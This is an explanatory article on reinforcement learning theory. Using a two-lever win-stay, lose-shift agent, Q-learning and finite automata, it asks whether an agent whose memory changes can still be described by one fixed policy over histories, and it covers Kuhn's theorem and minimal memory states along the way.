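# Whether agents with changing internal memory can be described by a fixed policy

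## What a policy is, and what it means for memory to change

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting step by step in an environment, a policy is a rule that determines how an agent acts in each situation. This definition is easy to apply to something like a thermostat, but harder to apply to an agent that learns or remembers, because such an agent can meet the same situation twice and act differently the second time. The agent may have switched policies. Or its memory may be part of the situation, in which case the memory has changed but the rule for choosing actions has not. Both accounts can be true of the same machine, and much theory depends on which one a theorist means.

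### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, formalizes this loop. At time t the agent has an internal state z_t, which holds everything it carries over from earlier steps. Its policy π turns that state into an action, a_t = π(z_t). After the next observation o_{t+1} arrives, a state-update function computes the new internal state z_{t+1} from z_t, a_t and o_{t+1}.

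At each step, the environment also gives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The aim is a high total reward over time. Because the interaction may never end, this total could be infinite, so theorists either discount, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1, or use the long-run average reward per step. The example below uses the average.

How much an agent needs to remember depends on what it can see. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the environment's full state, as a draughts player sees the whole board, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only observations that depend on the state, so it may need to remember earlier ones, as a poker player uses earlier bets to infer the other hands.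 Murphy presents both models as simplifications of the general loop. The MDP simplifies more, because it uses one symbol for the observation, the environment's state and the agent's internal state. This is convenient, but it means the notation cannot represent the case at issue here, an agent whose internal state changes while its environment looks the same.

### One word for several kinds of rule

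A memoryless policy maps the current observation alone to action probabilities. When the observation is the full state of the environment, theorists call the policy Markov. Sometimes the best memoryless policy is random. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent to which several places look like the same hall. Its best memoryless policy is to go east there with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west with probability √2 − 1, about 0.4. Policies with internal state can also use what the agent saw earlier.

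A stationary policy is the same at every time step, while a time-varying policy depends on the step. A history-based policy sets action probabilities based on the history, which is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. The table gives an example of each kind for an agent that pulls one of two levers at every step and sees whether it pays.

| Kind of policy | What the action depends on | Example |
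|---|---|---|
| Memoryless and stationary | The current observation | Always pull left |
| Memoryless and time-varying | The current observation and the time step | Left on odd steps, right on even steps |
| Agent-state | What the agent has stored | Keep one lever in memory, pull it, and replace it after a failure |
| History-based | Everything the agent has done and observed | Pull the lever with the better average so far |

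All of these are called policies, and authors differ on how much the word covers. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, distinguish six classes by whether the action depends on the history or on the agent's stored state, whether the rule varies with time, and whether it involves chance. They call the entire sequence of one-step rules, π = (π₁, π₂, …), a policy and each rule in it a control law. The same agent, following a new control law every day, therefore has one policy in their usage but a new policy every day if "policy" means the one-step rule.

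Their history-based classes are all time-varying, and a time-invariant version would add nothing. An agent that has its whole history can tell the current time step from the history's length, so a separate rule for every time step is equivalent to a single rule over histories of every length.

In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, which they note others call a history-based policy. They use "policy" only for the rule that turns the agent's stored state into an action. They grant that it can be convenient to think of an agent as having a separate function that updates its policy over time, but they treat any such function as part of the state-update function. Learning is commonly said to change the policy, but under their definitions it changes the agent's state while the policy stays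 fixed. They apply this even to DQN and MuZero, two DeepMind systems that learned to play games and that most researchers would describe as changing their policies millions of times.

### The win-stay, lose-shift learner

A small agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers is enough to make the question precise. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent does not know these probabilities and remembers only which lever to pull next. If the lever pays, the agent pulls it again; if not, it switches to the other.

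The rule goes back to *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952), which states it for two coins of unknown bias and a player who wins a dollar for every head. The player picks the first coin at random, keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. Robbins wanted to know how much such a player wins in the long run, which can be worked out in a few lines for the two levers.

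The agent leaves the left lever only when that lever fails, which happens on 0.2 of the pulls there. It leaves the right lever on 0.6 of the pulls there. Let x be the long-run share of pulls on the left. Over a long run the agent must leave the left lever as often as it comes back (give or take one), so

0.2x = 0.6(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.75. Another way to see it is that a stay on the left lasts 1/0.2 = 5 pulls on average and a stay on the right lasts 1/0.6, or about 1.67 pulls, and 5 out of 6.67 is three quarters. The average reward per pull is then

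0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Robbins gives the general formula. With success probabilities α and β, the chance of a success on a late toss tends to (α + β − 2αβ)/(2 − α − β), which for 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 again. His recursion also shows that each toss multiplies the gap to this long-run value by α + β − 1, which is 0.2 here. After a random first choice, the expected reward is 0.6 on the first pull, 0.68 on the second and 0.696 on the third.

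So the averages settle almost at once, but the agent keeps switching levers for as long as it runs, on 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its pulls.

### Three descriptions of the same agent

One can describe this agent as switching between two memoryless, stationary policies, "always left" and "always right". A learning rule selects which policy from a given set the agent uses next, based on the history so far. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022), a paper on learning in games, describes learning this way, treating win-stay, lose-shift as a class of algorithms in which a player keeps its policy while it is satisfied with its performance and may try another when it is not. The paper concentrates on players who pick each new policy from a subset of their stationary ones. The lever-puller is an extreme case because it has only two policies and switches after a single failure.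 Under this description, the agent changes its policy on three pulls in ten.

One can also describe the lever-puller as following a single fixed rule that uses one bit of memory, set to either left or right. The policy is to pull the lever that matches the bit, and the state-update function keeps the bit the same after a payoff and flips it after a failure. Neither function changes. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025) describes agents in this form, with a finite set of internal states, one set of probabilities for the action given the internal state and the observation, and another for the move to the next internal state. With two internal states, the lever-puller is about the smallest agent of this form that has any memory.

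Whether behaviour counts as memoryless depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. Suppose each payoff came with a slip of paper naming the lever that produced it. The agent could then discard its one bit of memory and act on the slip, and the same behaviour would count as memoryless.

Finally, one can describe the agent as a fixed rule over histories. Given the record of all pulls and payoffs so far, the agent pulls the last lever again if it paid and the other one if it did not. If the record is empty, it chooses at random. This rule has no internal memory to update, and only its input grows. Under stated assumptions, a rule of this kind exists for any agent, though it may not be this short. Each pull has four possible outcomes (two levers, paid or not), so a table with a row for every possible history of 20 pulls would have about 1.1 trillion rows. The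 lever-puller can do without such a table only because its rule ignores everything except the last pull.

All three descriptions are accurate. An agent might start on the left lever, fail, move right, get a reward, stay, fail again and move back to the left. That run has probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048 under all three descriptions, and every other run's probability is also the same under all three. Observing the agent's behaviour alone therefore could not provide evidence for one description over the others.

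The agreement holds only for histories that the given agent and environment can produce together with probability above zero, which Abel and colleagues call realizable. Another rule over histories is to start with the first lever and switch once for every failure since. When the agent acts alone, this rule produces the same pulls as before. But the rules differ if, after the agent's first successful pull on the left, a bystander pulls the right lever and gets paid. "Repeat the last lever if it paid" then selects the right lever, while "switch once for every failure" selects the left, because nothing has failed. No amount of watching the undisturbed agent would reveal which rule it follows.

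### Describing an agent and choosing one

If the descriptions agree about behaviour, the dispute must be about which of them an analysis may use. Discussions of changing agents tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a fixed policy describes the agent's behaviour, meaning that some unchanging rule gives the right probability to everything the agent does. For the lever-puller, the answer is plainly yes. The second, which that answer does not settle, is whether the policy is the right object to optimise, test or reason about.

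When the goal is to maximise reward, whether memory helps depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knows that the left lever is better should build an agent that always pulls left. Its average reward is 0.8, and memory would not raise it. Suppose instead the designer knows only that one lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. An agent that ignores its past rewards and pulls left with a fixed probability q averages 0.6, whatever q is, because what it gains under one arrangement it loses under the other. Win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.7 under both arrangements. Robbins shows that a rule using all past results can do better still. His player tries each option at times fixed in advance, which make up an ever smaller share of all pulls, and otherwise picks the option with the better average so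 far. With these levers, its average reward tends to 0.8.

A fixed rule over histories describes every one of these agents. The agents differ in how much of the history their rules use, and a designer who searches only among policies like "always left" and "always right" will never find the better ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of this kind of problem, similarly distinguishes evaluating a rule from finding the best one. One can evaluate a rule by assuming known success probabilities, as the calculation of 0.7 did, but to optimise, one has to treat them as unknown, since otherwise the problem is trivial.

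A best rule over histories may exist without anyone being able to compute it. In the survey's version of the problem, which has two levers, the best rule for a trial of fixed length depends only on the number of successes and failures on each lever and the time step. Even so, the survey reports that a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, running 2019 software, could compute and store the full set of best actions only for trials of up to 1,440 pulls. More complex agents can still be described by a rule over whole histories, but searching all such rules for the best one is impractical.

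The agent's rule for updating the bit stays the same, which makes the figure of 0.7 predictable. Someone who thinks of the agent as switching policies three times in ten pulls might miss this and wrongly conclude that nothing learned about it today will hold tomorrow.

The opposite mistake is easy to make in testing. Suppose an engineer sets the bit to left, allows one pull, resets the bit to left and repeats this a thousand times. The agent pulls left every time, so "always left" fits the record. But it doesn't describe the agent in ordinary use, where the agent pulls right a quarter of the time and earns 0.7, while "always left" would earn 0.8. The agent followed the same fixed rule in the trials and in ordinary use, but the engineer tested it with only one of the two values its memory can take.

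## Describing any agent as one fixed rule over its whole history

The lever-puller has a short rule over histories, but it is about as simple as an agent can be. An agent with millions of adjustable weights, a notebook and a random number generator also has such a rule, provided that its memory changes only in certain ways. The argument for this, and for why the rule matters, rests on four premises:

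1. The agent's starting memory is fixed, or comes from a fixed probability distribution.
2. Each update of the memory uses only the old memory, the agent's action, the new observation and private randomness.
3. Nothing else writes to the memory.
4. The environment responds only to the agent's actions.

"Memory" here means the agent state, which is everything stored inside the agent that can affect its later behaviour. This includes any internal clock, so an agent that learns more slowly as it ages can still have a fixed update rule. A program that rewrites itself can have one too, if its text counts as part of the agent state, because the machine that runs it stays fixed. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on designing agents for computers of limited speed and size, describes such a machine as a fixed interpreter. At each step, the interpreter takes in the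 program, the internal state and a percept (the paper's word for an observation), and returns an action and the next internal state.

"Private" randomness means random draws that nothing outside the agent can influence, and that nothing outside can detect except through the agent's actions. This condition is unnecessary in the simplest case, but it matters when the memory is random.

### The argument when memory is not random

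Suppose the agent starts in a known state s₀ and its updates involve no chance. Then, by induction, the history determines the agent state at every step. Before the first action, the history is empty and the agent state is s₀. Now suppose the history determines the agent state at some step. By premises 2 and 3, the state after the next action and observation depends only on the current state, that action and that observation. The extended history determines all three, so it also determines the new state.

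After history h, the agent is in state U(h), and its agent-state policy π takes action a with probability π(a|U(h)). These probabilities depend only on h, so they define a history-based policy. The function from histories to action probabilities stays the same even as the agent's weights and notes change.

Every agent that meets the premises has a rule over histories, but many rules over histories cannot be implemented by any agent with finite memory. Abel and colleagues point out that such an agent cannot keep histories of arbitrary length, so it can use only those functions from histories to agent states that it can compute one step at a time.

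Russell and Subramanian's version of the rule, which they call the agent function, takes only the percepts as input. It can omit the actions because their programs are deterministic, so the program and the percepts determine what the agent did. If a program uses random draws, the input must also include the actions, because they carry information about the results of those draws.

### The argument when memory is random

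A careless lever-puller might flip its bit after a failure only nine times in ten. After a failure on the left lever, the history then determines only the probability of each bit value, 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. That is enough to give the probability of each possible next pull.

In general, picture an observer who knows the agent's design and sees its history but cannot look inside. For each agent state s, the observer keeps a weight b(s), the probability that the agent is in that state given the history so far. Before the first action, the weights are just the starting distribution. The observer's probability that the next action will be a is

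Σₛ b(s) π(a|s).

Let u(s′|s,a,o) be the probability that the agent moves from state s to state s′ after action a and observation o. When the observer has seen a and o, the new weights are

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) π(a|s) u(s′|s,a,o).

The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the weights to add up to 1 by dividing each one by Σₛ b(s) π(a|s), the probability the observer had given to the action.

The formula includes the factor π(a|s) because the action is evidence about the state that produced it, so states in which a was likely gain weight and the others lose it. The factor u then moves the weight to the states the update may have taken the agent to. The observation appears only in u because it is not evidence about the old state, since the environment had no access to the agent's random draws beyond what the actions had already revealed. The formula therefore depends on the word "private" in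 premise 2. If the lever machine had a lamp that showed the agent's hidden bit, the observer should treat the lamp as evidence, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

The same induction works with weights in place of states. The starting weights are fixed, and each new set of weights depends only on the old weights, the action and the observation. The history therefore determines the weights, which determine the action probabilities.

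Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, derive this formula for players in games on graphs, where a player's memory is a finite machine that may randomise its initial state, actions and updates. Their derivation relies on conditions close to the premises above: memory updates depend only on the latest memory state, the game's state and the action; these updates are independent of the game's random moves; and the other player's choices do not depend on the memory.

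The formula would require dividing by zero if an action had probability zero in every state that still has nonzero weight. In that case, Main and Randour ignore the action as evidence and only update the memory. They prove that two rules give the same results against every opponent exactly when they agree on all the histories that one of them can produce, so the choice of convention doesn't affect outcomes.

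### An agent that tosses one coin

An agent might toss a coin before it starts and then always pull the lever the coin picked, whatever reward it gets. The starting weights are 1/2 for left and 1/2 for right, so the first pull goes left with probability 1/2. If the coin had picked right, the agent would never pull left. So after one left pull, the weight on left is 1, and every later pull goes left with probability 1.

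This agent's history-based policy is to choose the first lever at random and then always repeat that choice. The policy depends on the past, but the agent learns nothing because payoffs never affect its choices. Instead of tossing a coin in advance, a second agent might pick a lever at random at the first pull and record its choice. The two agents have different mechanisms but the same history-based policy.

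A memoryless policy cannot reproduce this behaviour. One that pulls each lever with probability 1/2 at every step matches the coin-tossing agent's probability for each single pull and its expected reward of 0.6 per pull. But it produces ten left pulls in a row with probability 1/1,024, while the coin-tossing agent does so with probability 1/2. Over a long run, the memoryless agent averages 0.6 per pull, while the coin-tossing agent averages either 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the coin.

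If the coin-tossing agent instead pulls the wrong lever with probability 0.1, then after one left pull, the probability that the coin picked left is 0.9. The probability that the next pull is also left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two left pulls, the probability that the coin picked left is 81/82, or about 0.988. If the second pull is right instead, that probability drops back to 1/2. It depends only on how many more times the agent has pulled left than right. With a lead of d, the odds that the coin picked left are 9ᵈ to 1.

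*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, remarks that learning agents are not Markov, since their actions depend on more than the last action and percept. But not every non-Markov agent learns. The agent with the unsteady hand learns nothing, even though its next pull depends on its entire record of pulls.

It also shows that the history-based policy can be much harder to run than the agent. The agent needs only one bit of memory, while the observer needs a counter with no upper limit because every value of d gives a slightly different probability for the next pull. Main and Randour prove that, in general, finite machines that randomise both their starting state and their actions can produce behaviour that no finite machine randomising only its actions can match.

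These rules can give wrong predictions if the agent did not make the choices in the record itself. Suppose a bystander makes the first pull in place of the original, steady-handed agent, and pulls the right lever. The agent's coin may still have picked either lever, so the agent's own first pull is as likely to be left as right. But its history-based policy assigns probability 1 to the right lever, because the record begins with a pull on the right. The agent could easily have produced this record, so the prediction is wrong only because the bystander made the first pull.

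### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists have distinguished between tossing one coin at the start and tossing a new coin at every step since the early 1950s. A pure strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player may face. In a mixed strategy, the player picks one such plan at random before play begins and follows it throughout. In a behaviour strategy, the player makes a new random choice at each decision. The agent that tosses a coin once and then always moves in the same direction uses a mixed strategy over two plans, "always left" and "always right".

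Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem states that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do. A player has perfect recall if, at each move, it remembers what it did and what information it had at all its earlier moves. A poker player can have perfect recall without seeing anyone else's cards. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) explains that, for players with perfect recall, every behaviour strategy also has an equivalent mixed strategy.

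In the theorem's construction, the probability of action a after history h is the total probability of the plans that agree with h and choose a next, divided by the total probability of all plans that agree with h. For the coin-tossing agent, both plans agree with the empty history and one of them chooses left, so the probability of left is 1/2. After a left pull, only "always left" still agrees, so the probability of left is 1. This is the observer's formula with the plan in place of the agent state. A mixed strategy is the special case in which all the randomness comes at the start.

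Without perfect recall, the construction can fail. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives a one-player example that also applies to the levers. Suppose a player pulls twice and forgets the first pull before making the second. A coin tossed in advance can make the pulls "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half. Suppose instead that the player randomises separately at each pull, going left with probability p the first time and q the second. To rule out "left, right", p(1 − q) must be zero, so either p = 0 or q = 1. But "left, left" never happens if p = 0, and "right, right" never happens if q = 1, so no choice of p and q gives the same distribution as the coin.

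Thompson's *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952), a RAND Corporation research memorandum that already credits Kuhn with the theorem, proves that perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient. In a finite game without perfect recall, no translation from mixed to behaviour strategies preserves the players' expected payoffs in every case. More recent papers keep this condition and extend the theorem to broader settings. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) covers players who do not know of every possible move, and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) restates the result for games described without the usual tree of moves.

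An agent that forgets can still be described by a fixed rule over its whole history, because the four premises don't restrict how much the agent remembers. The rule takes as input the full record, which the observer keeps even when the agent has discarded nearly all of it. Kuhn's theorem requires perfect recall, but this description does not. Limited recall is a restriction only when the agent itself has to carry out the rule, which is the difficulty in choosing policies for agents that lose memory.

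### From behaviour to reward

Premises 1 to 3 yield a history-based policy, λ(a|h), but they do not guarantee that λ determines how much reward the agent earns. That also requires the environment to respond only to the agent's actions.

If the environment responds only to the history of actions and observations, the probability of any history is a product with two factors for each step: λ(a|h), the probability of the agent's action given the history so far, and e(o|h,a), the probability of the observation given that history and action. The agent affects this product only through λ. Since the rewards depend on the actions and observations, the expected reward also depends on the agent only through λ. Two agents with the same history-based policy therefore have the same expected reward in every such environment, even if they work differently inside. Russell and Subramanian build this into their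 definitions by making the value of a program the value of the agent function it implements.

Now suppose that the lever machine scans each agent and rewards only those that store a single bit. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents both start on the left lever. One stores a single bit, and the other stores a complete log and looks up the last entry. They have the same history-based policy, but the one-bit agent still averages 0.7 per pull while the agent with the log gets nothing. The policy still gives the right probability for each agent's next pull, but it no longer determines the reward.

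Leike calls the setting in which premise 4 holds the dualistic model, because agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on hardware inside it. He keeps the model in his thesis anyway, on the grounds that decision theory for embedded agents was underdeveloped in 2016.

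### Who uses this description

This description is standard in general reinforcement learning, which drops the assumption that the agent can see the environment's full state. Leike's chapter on acting, which mostly follows earlier work by Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore, treats every policy as history-based and usually does not distinguish between agent and policy. The theory uses whole histories because an environment may depend on any detail of the past, so no shorter summary works for every environment.

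Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) go further in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, holding that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". They define an agent the same way as the paper on bounded agents, which David Abel also led, but drop that paper's separate meaning for "policy". They contrast their definition with a mechanistic account of what goes on inside an agent. The choice of terms seems to depend on the theory's purpose, since a theory of agents with limited memory has to include the mechanism, while a theory of how experience affects behaviour can leave it out.

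*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes a policy as specifying action probabilities at each time, given the past history and the current state. It says that online learning algorithms determine this policy, which is often nonstationary and depends on the history. Under this definition, as in Sinha and Mahajan's usage, a whole trial runs under one policy even if the algorithm learns throughout.

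### Whether the description is empty

Because a fixed rule can describe any agent, we may learn very little about an agent by describing it this way. The two-lever table has 1.1 trillion rows for histories of 20 pulls and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for histories of 40. A single run passes through only one history of each length, so some table will match whatever the agent does in that run, and the remaining rows can contain anything.

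This freedom can make it hard to estimate a policy's reward from data that another policy produced. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) constructs two policies that make identical choices except after one particular sequence, in which every action has been L. One policy then plays L again and earns 1, and the other plays R and earns 0. An estimator that uses the policies' choices only at the histories in its data cannot distinguish them unless that sequence appears. With runs of length H, this happens with probability on the order of 1/2ᴴ, so the number of runs needed grows like 2ᴴ, which is about a million for H = 20. The environment in this example is fully known, so the difficulty comes entirely from the policies.

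The table also does not show how the agent works. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) looks at agents that pursue a task with several stages, where a small hidden machine tracks the stage and sets the rewards. The paper tries to recover the machine from the states that the agent visits. But different machines can lead to the same history-based policy, and even a complete table would not distinguish them. The paper therefore counts such machines as equivalent and does not try to choose between them.

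The table's main shortcoming is that it doesn't describe how the agent generalises. If we know that the lever-puller stores one bit, we can predict its behaviour after a million pulls, having seen only a few. We can't predict anything about longer histories from the rows for short ones alone, because those rows don't constrain the missing ones.

Most tables do not correspond to any agent that a given computer can run. Russell and Subramanian observe that every program has an agent function, but a given computer can implement only some agent functions. They give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Suppose a deterministic agent chooses between two actions and receives one of two observations at each step. A table for 30 steps needs more than a billion rows, one for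 each possible sequence of earlier observations, and each row can name either action. This gives more than 2 to the power of a billion possible tables, so nearly all of them have no program on that computer.

These complaints are all correct, and a table of choices plainly does not explain the agent. But the induction shows only that a fixed rule exists, and the complaints don't refute that.

The existence claim is still useful because it lets a theorist put an upper limit on a learning algorithm's expected reward without knowing how the algorithm learns. Leike notes that every environment has an optimal policy over histories if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and the discounts have a finite sum. No learning algorithm that meets the four premises can expect more reward than this policy in that environment, because the algorithm is itself a policy over histories.

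Russell and Subramanian propose that agent designers look for the best program rather than the best agent function. They object that perfect rationality optimises over all agent functions, including ones that a machine can't run. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end, for example, would choose perfect moves but lose on time, so its agent function is not the perfect one. They still use the agent function to measure how well each program does.

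The existence claim can also be false, so it isn't empty. No single run could refute it, but it can be tested by starting many copies of an agent in the same way, selecting the runs with identical histories so far, and comparing what the copies do next. If the four premises hold, the next actions differ only by chance. If the copies tend to pull left on weekdays and right at weekends, and no observation reveals the day, then something outside the history is affecting the agent's memory or choices, and at least one premise is false. Matching histories quickly become rare as runs get longer, so in practice the test works only for short runs.

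## Agents as a finite memory with a fixed update rule

A table over whole histories gives the right probabilities, but it doesn't show how the agent produces them, and it soon grows too large for any computer to store. Real agents keep a limited memory and update it as they go. A description of this process can still use a fixed rule, and it also covers how much the agent stores and how each memory state leads to the next.

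Abel and colleagues define a bounded agent as a finite set S of agent states, a starting state s₀, an agent-state policy π and a state-update function u. At each step, an agent in state s draws an action a from the probabilities π(·|s), receives an observation o and moves to the state u(s, a, o). Its size is the number of states in S, so a lever-puller with one bit of memory has size two.

This account is narrower than the one in the previous section, because S must be finite and the update must be deterministic, so randomness can enter only when the agent chooses an action. Abel and colleagues grant that random updates would let an agent of a given size do more.

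### A Q-learner in this form

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that most people would describe as changing its policy. It keeps a table of values Q(x, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation x. Suppose there are ten situations and two actions, so the table has 20 values. When action a in situation x brings reward r and leads to situation x′, the algorithm moves one value part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

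Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)].

The step size α sets how far each update moves the value. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. ε shrinks over time.

To turn this into a bounded agent, put everything that changes into the agent state. That means the table, the current situation x, a step counter that determines α and ε, and the seed from which the program computes its next "random" number. Given the action a and an observation made up of r and x′, the update function does four things:

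1. It corrects the value for x and a by the formula above and rounds the result to a number the table can store.
2. It adds one to the counter, unless the counter is already at its maximum.
3. It computes the next seed.
4. It replaces x with x′.

The policy reads the seed to decide whether to explore, and otherwise picks the action with the highest value for x. The policy and the update function never change. What people call the learning step is now the first item in the update function. Exploration is deterministic because the seed is part of the state. Two copies with different seeds start in different states, so they count as different agents.

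If each of the 20 values takes 8 bits, the table takes 160 bits and has 2¹⁶⁰ possible configurations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Including the ten situations, a 16-bit counter and a 32-bit seed, the agent has about 4 × 10⁶³ states. Nobody could list its update function state by state, but a program that computes it would fit on a page.

Finite memory also changes what the agent does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the values lie between 0 and 10, and 8 bits can represent them only in increments of about 0.04. With α = 0.1, an error smaller than about 0.2 changes a value by less than half an increment, and rounding undoes the change. The textbook algorithm, which uses exact numbers, would keep adjusting. Abel and colleagues leave open whether any bounded version of Q-learning can keep the classical guarantee of convergence, since it is unclear how to shrink the step size α properly with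 only finitely many states.

Most differences between tables do not affect the agent's current behaviour. Leaving exploration aside, the table affects the next action only through the preferred action in each of the ten situations, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memoryless policies. Two tables can select the same policy now and lead to different policies later. In one, the preferred action's lead may be so small that a single bad reward reverses the order, while in the other a reversal would take dozens. So an observer who records only which policy the agent is following cannot tell which it will follow next.

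### Controllers and automata

Researchers on partially observable problems call a machine of this kind a finite-state controller. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, cite work from as early as 1999 on improving such controllers by gradient methods. Their version allows random updates. In their example, a user says "yes" to a chatbot, which can interpret the answer only by using the earlier conversation. The chatbot's agent state might hold the user's intent, the things already mentioned and the status of the dialogue. The state-update function revises this summary after each utterance, and the policy chooses a reply based on the summary alone.

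If the memory has enough states to hold every history, the two functions together could reproduce any history-based policy. Earlier methods often fixed the update function in advance or trained it to predict the next observation. Kar and colleagues instead adjust both functions to raise the total reward. They argue that prediction is only an intermediate goal and may require a much larger memory.

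Game theorists arrived at nearly the same object while studying a different problem. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studies two players who each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Rubinstein requires each player to use a finite machine with a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that selects the next state from the current state and the opponent's move.

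A machine that always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, also needs two. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds before forgiving it needs four. Tit-for-tat and grim have the same two states and the same action in each, so they differ only in the update function. Saying that a player "switches between cooperating and defecting" would therefore not distinguish them.

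In Rubinstein's game, each player also pays a tiny fee in every round for each state its machine keeps, whether or not the machine uses it. Two grim players never defect against each other, so either could drop its defecting state and save the fee without losing anything. But it could then no longer punish defection, which would give the other player a reason to defect. Rubinstein proves that permanent cooperation cannot be a solution of this game. A rule's responses to events that never happen also take up memory.

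The advantage of a larger memory depends on the size of the opponent's memory. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by differing. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* collects results for players who may choose their machines at random within a size limit. If one player has n states and the other's number of states grows more slowly than any exponential in n, the larger machine gains essentially nothing in the long run. If the larger machine has more than 2ⁿ states, by a sufficient margin, it wins almost every round. In that case the smaller machine has log₂ n bits of memory and the larger has somewhat more than n bits. For n = 1,024, that is 10 bits against more than a thousand, though the theorems hold only in the limit of large n.

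### The smallest machine for a given rule

Programs often store more than their behaviour requires, as the lever-puller did when it kept a complete log. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) shows how few states are enough. What remains of a strategy after any given history is itself a strategy, and the smallest automaton that can carry out the original has one state for each distinct strategy that can remain.

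The continuation after a history h is the rule that gives the agent's action probabilities after h and after everything that could follow it. If a machine with deterministic updates is in the same state after two histories, the same later events will take it through the same states and give the same action probabilities, so the two continuations are the same. Histories with different continuations must therefore lead to different states, and the machine needs at least as many states as there are different continuations.

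A machine with one state per continuation is also enough. Each continuation contains the probabilities for the next action. After action a and observation o, the new continuation is the part of the old one that begins with a and o. The next state therefore depends only on the current state, a and o, as a state-update function requires.

Win-stay, lose-shift needs two memory states, one in which the agent will pull left next and one in which it will pull right. Whatever has happened before, what the agent does after its next pull depends only on that pull and its result. A version that picks its first lever at random needs a third state, which it leaves after one pull and never enters again.

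Some agents pull the lever with more wins so far and toss a coin when the levers are level. The number of states this rule needs depends on whether anyone else can pull the levers. Suppose left is k wins ahead, and a bystander then pulls the right lever and wins each time. The rule selects right for certain only after k + 1 of these wins. This number is different for every k, so no finite number of states is enough. If the agent always acts alone, three states are enough: no wins yet, left ahead, and right ahead. After the first win, the agent never pulls the other lever again, because the winning lever is ahead and failures do not count against it.

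Kalai and Stanford's count covers all histories, including those with the bystander. Neyman's count covers only histories that the strategy could have produced, and treats two strategies as equivalent if they play identically against every opponent. Some rules need unlimited memory by either count. One example is an agent that scores each lever by wins minus failures and pulls the one with the higher score, choosing left when they are tied. If left leads by k, the agent switches after exactly k + 1 failures in a row, and its own play can produce any k. A program that stores the lead in 8 bits follows this rule only until the lead is too large to store.

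The argument assumed deterministic updates. An agent with random updates can have fewer states than its behaviour has continuations. The careless lever-puller, which flips its bit after a failure with probability 0.9, has two states. Its behaviour has four continuations, because the next pull goes left with probability 1, 0.9, 0.1 or 0, depending on the last lever and whether it paid. An agent with deterministic updates can reproduce this behaviour with four states by randomising its choice of action instead. But no finite number of states is enough to reproduce, with deterministic updates, the agent that tosses a coin at the start and then pulls the wrong lever a tenth of the time, for the same reason that its observer needed a counter with no upper limit. That agent is therefore not a bounded agent as Abel and colleagues define one, although it stores a single bit.

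A simpler way to shrink a memory is to merge duplicate states. Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, merges two memory states if they lead to the same action for every observation and to the same next state for every action and observation. This test can miss some duplicates. For example, suppose an agent has two memory states, and in each one it always pulls left and stays in that state. The agent behaves identically from either state, but the two fail the test because their next states differ.

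Ivanov also shows that finding the smallest memory for a task is a different problem from finding the smallest memory for a given rule. In his example, an agent sees five binary digits and must then report whether at least three were ones. A counter of ones that stops at three needs four states. A memory that groups histories by their possible future observations needs at least five, because it tracks how many digits remain, which the counter does not need to do.

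### Networks that learn with frozen weights

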